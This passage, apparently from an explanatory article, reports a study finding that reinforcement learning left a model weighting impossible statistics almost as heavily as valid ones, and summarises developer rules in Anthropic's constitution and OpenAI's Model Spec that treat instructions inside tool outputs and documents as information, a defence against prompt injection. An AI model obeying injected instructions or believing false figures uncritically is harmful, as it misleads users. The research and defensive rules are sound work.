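| Reinforcement learning, first round | +0.61 | +0.53 | +0.05 |
| Reinforcement learning, second round | +0.67 | +0.61 | +0.06 |

Preference training slightly reduced the model's response to the described method, and reinforcement learning then raised it above its original level. Part of this change was an improvement, because the model became better at distinguishing a suitable method from inappropriate jargon. But throughout training, it gave impossible statistics almost as much weight as valid ones. The final difference of 0.06 was statistically reliable but tiny compared with the 0.67 the analyst gained from a good description and valid statistics.

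Pradhan and Goley suggest that reinforcement learning on well-posed problems teaches a model to reason from the numbers it receives without checking them. They propose including problems with false premises, so that a model has to check the figures to earn its reward. They did not train a model this way, and their results come from a single model family.

### What do developers say they want?

In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to treat instructions in documents, search results and tool outputs as information, not as commands. It also asks Claude to judge how much to trust their content. Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless the tool is clearly faulty, but should be sceptical of low-quality websites.

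Under OpenAI's Model Spec, tool outputs, quoted text and attachments have no authority to issue instructions by default. That rule addresses prompt injection, but it doesn't determine how much a model should believe a web page that contains a false price and no instructions.

Outside researchers have tested parts of these aims. Zhang and colleagues measured whether recent models from both companies follow a source's track record. Ashkinaze and colleagues came closer to Anthropic's example by comparing reliable and unreliable news sites, but the Claude model in their table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, predates the constitution. Neither experiment tested whether a model trusts a dependable tool more than a poor website.
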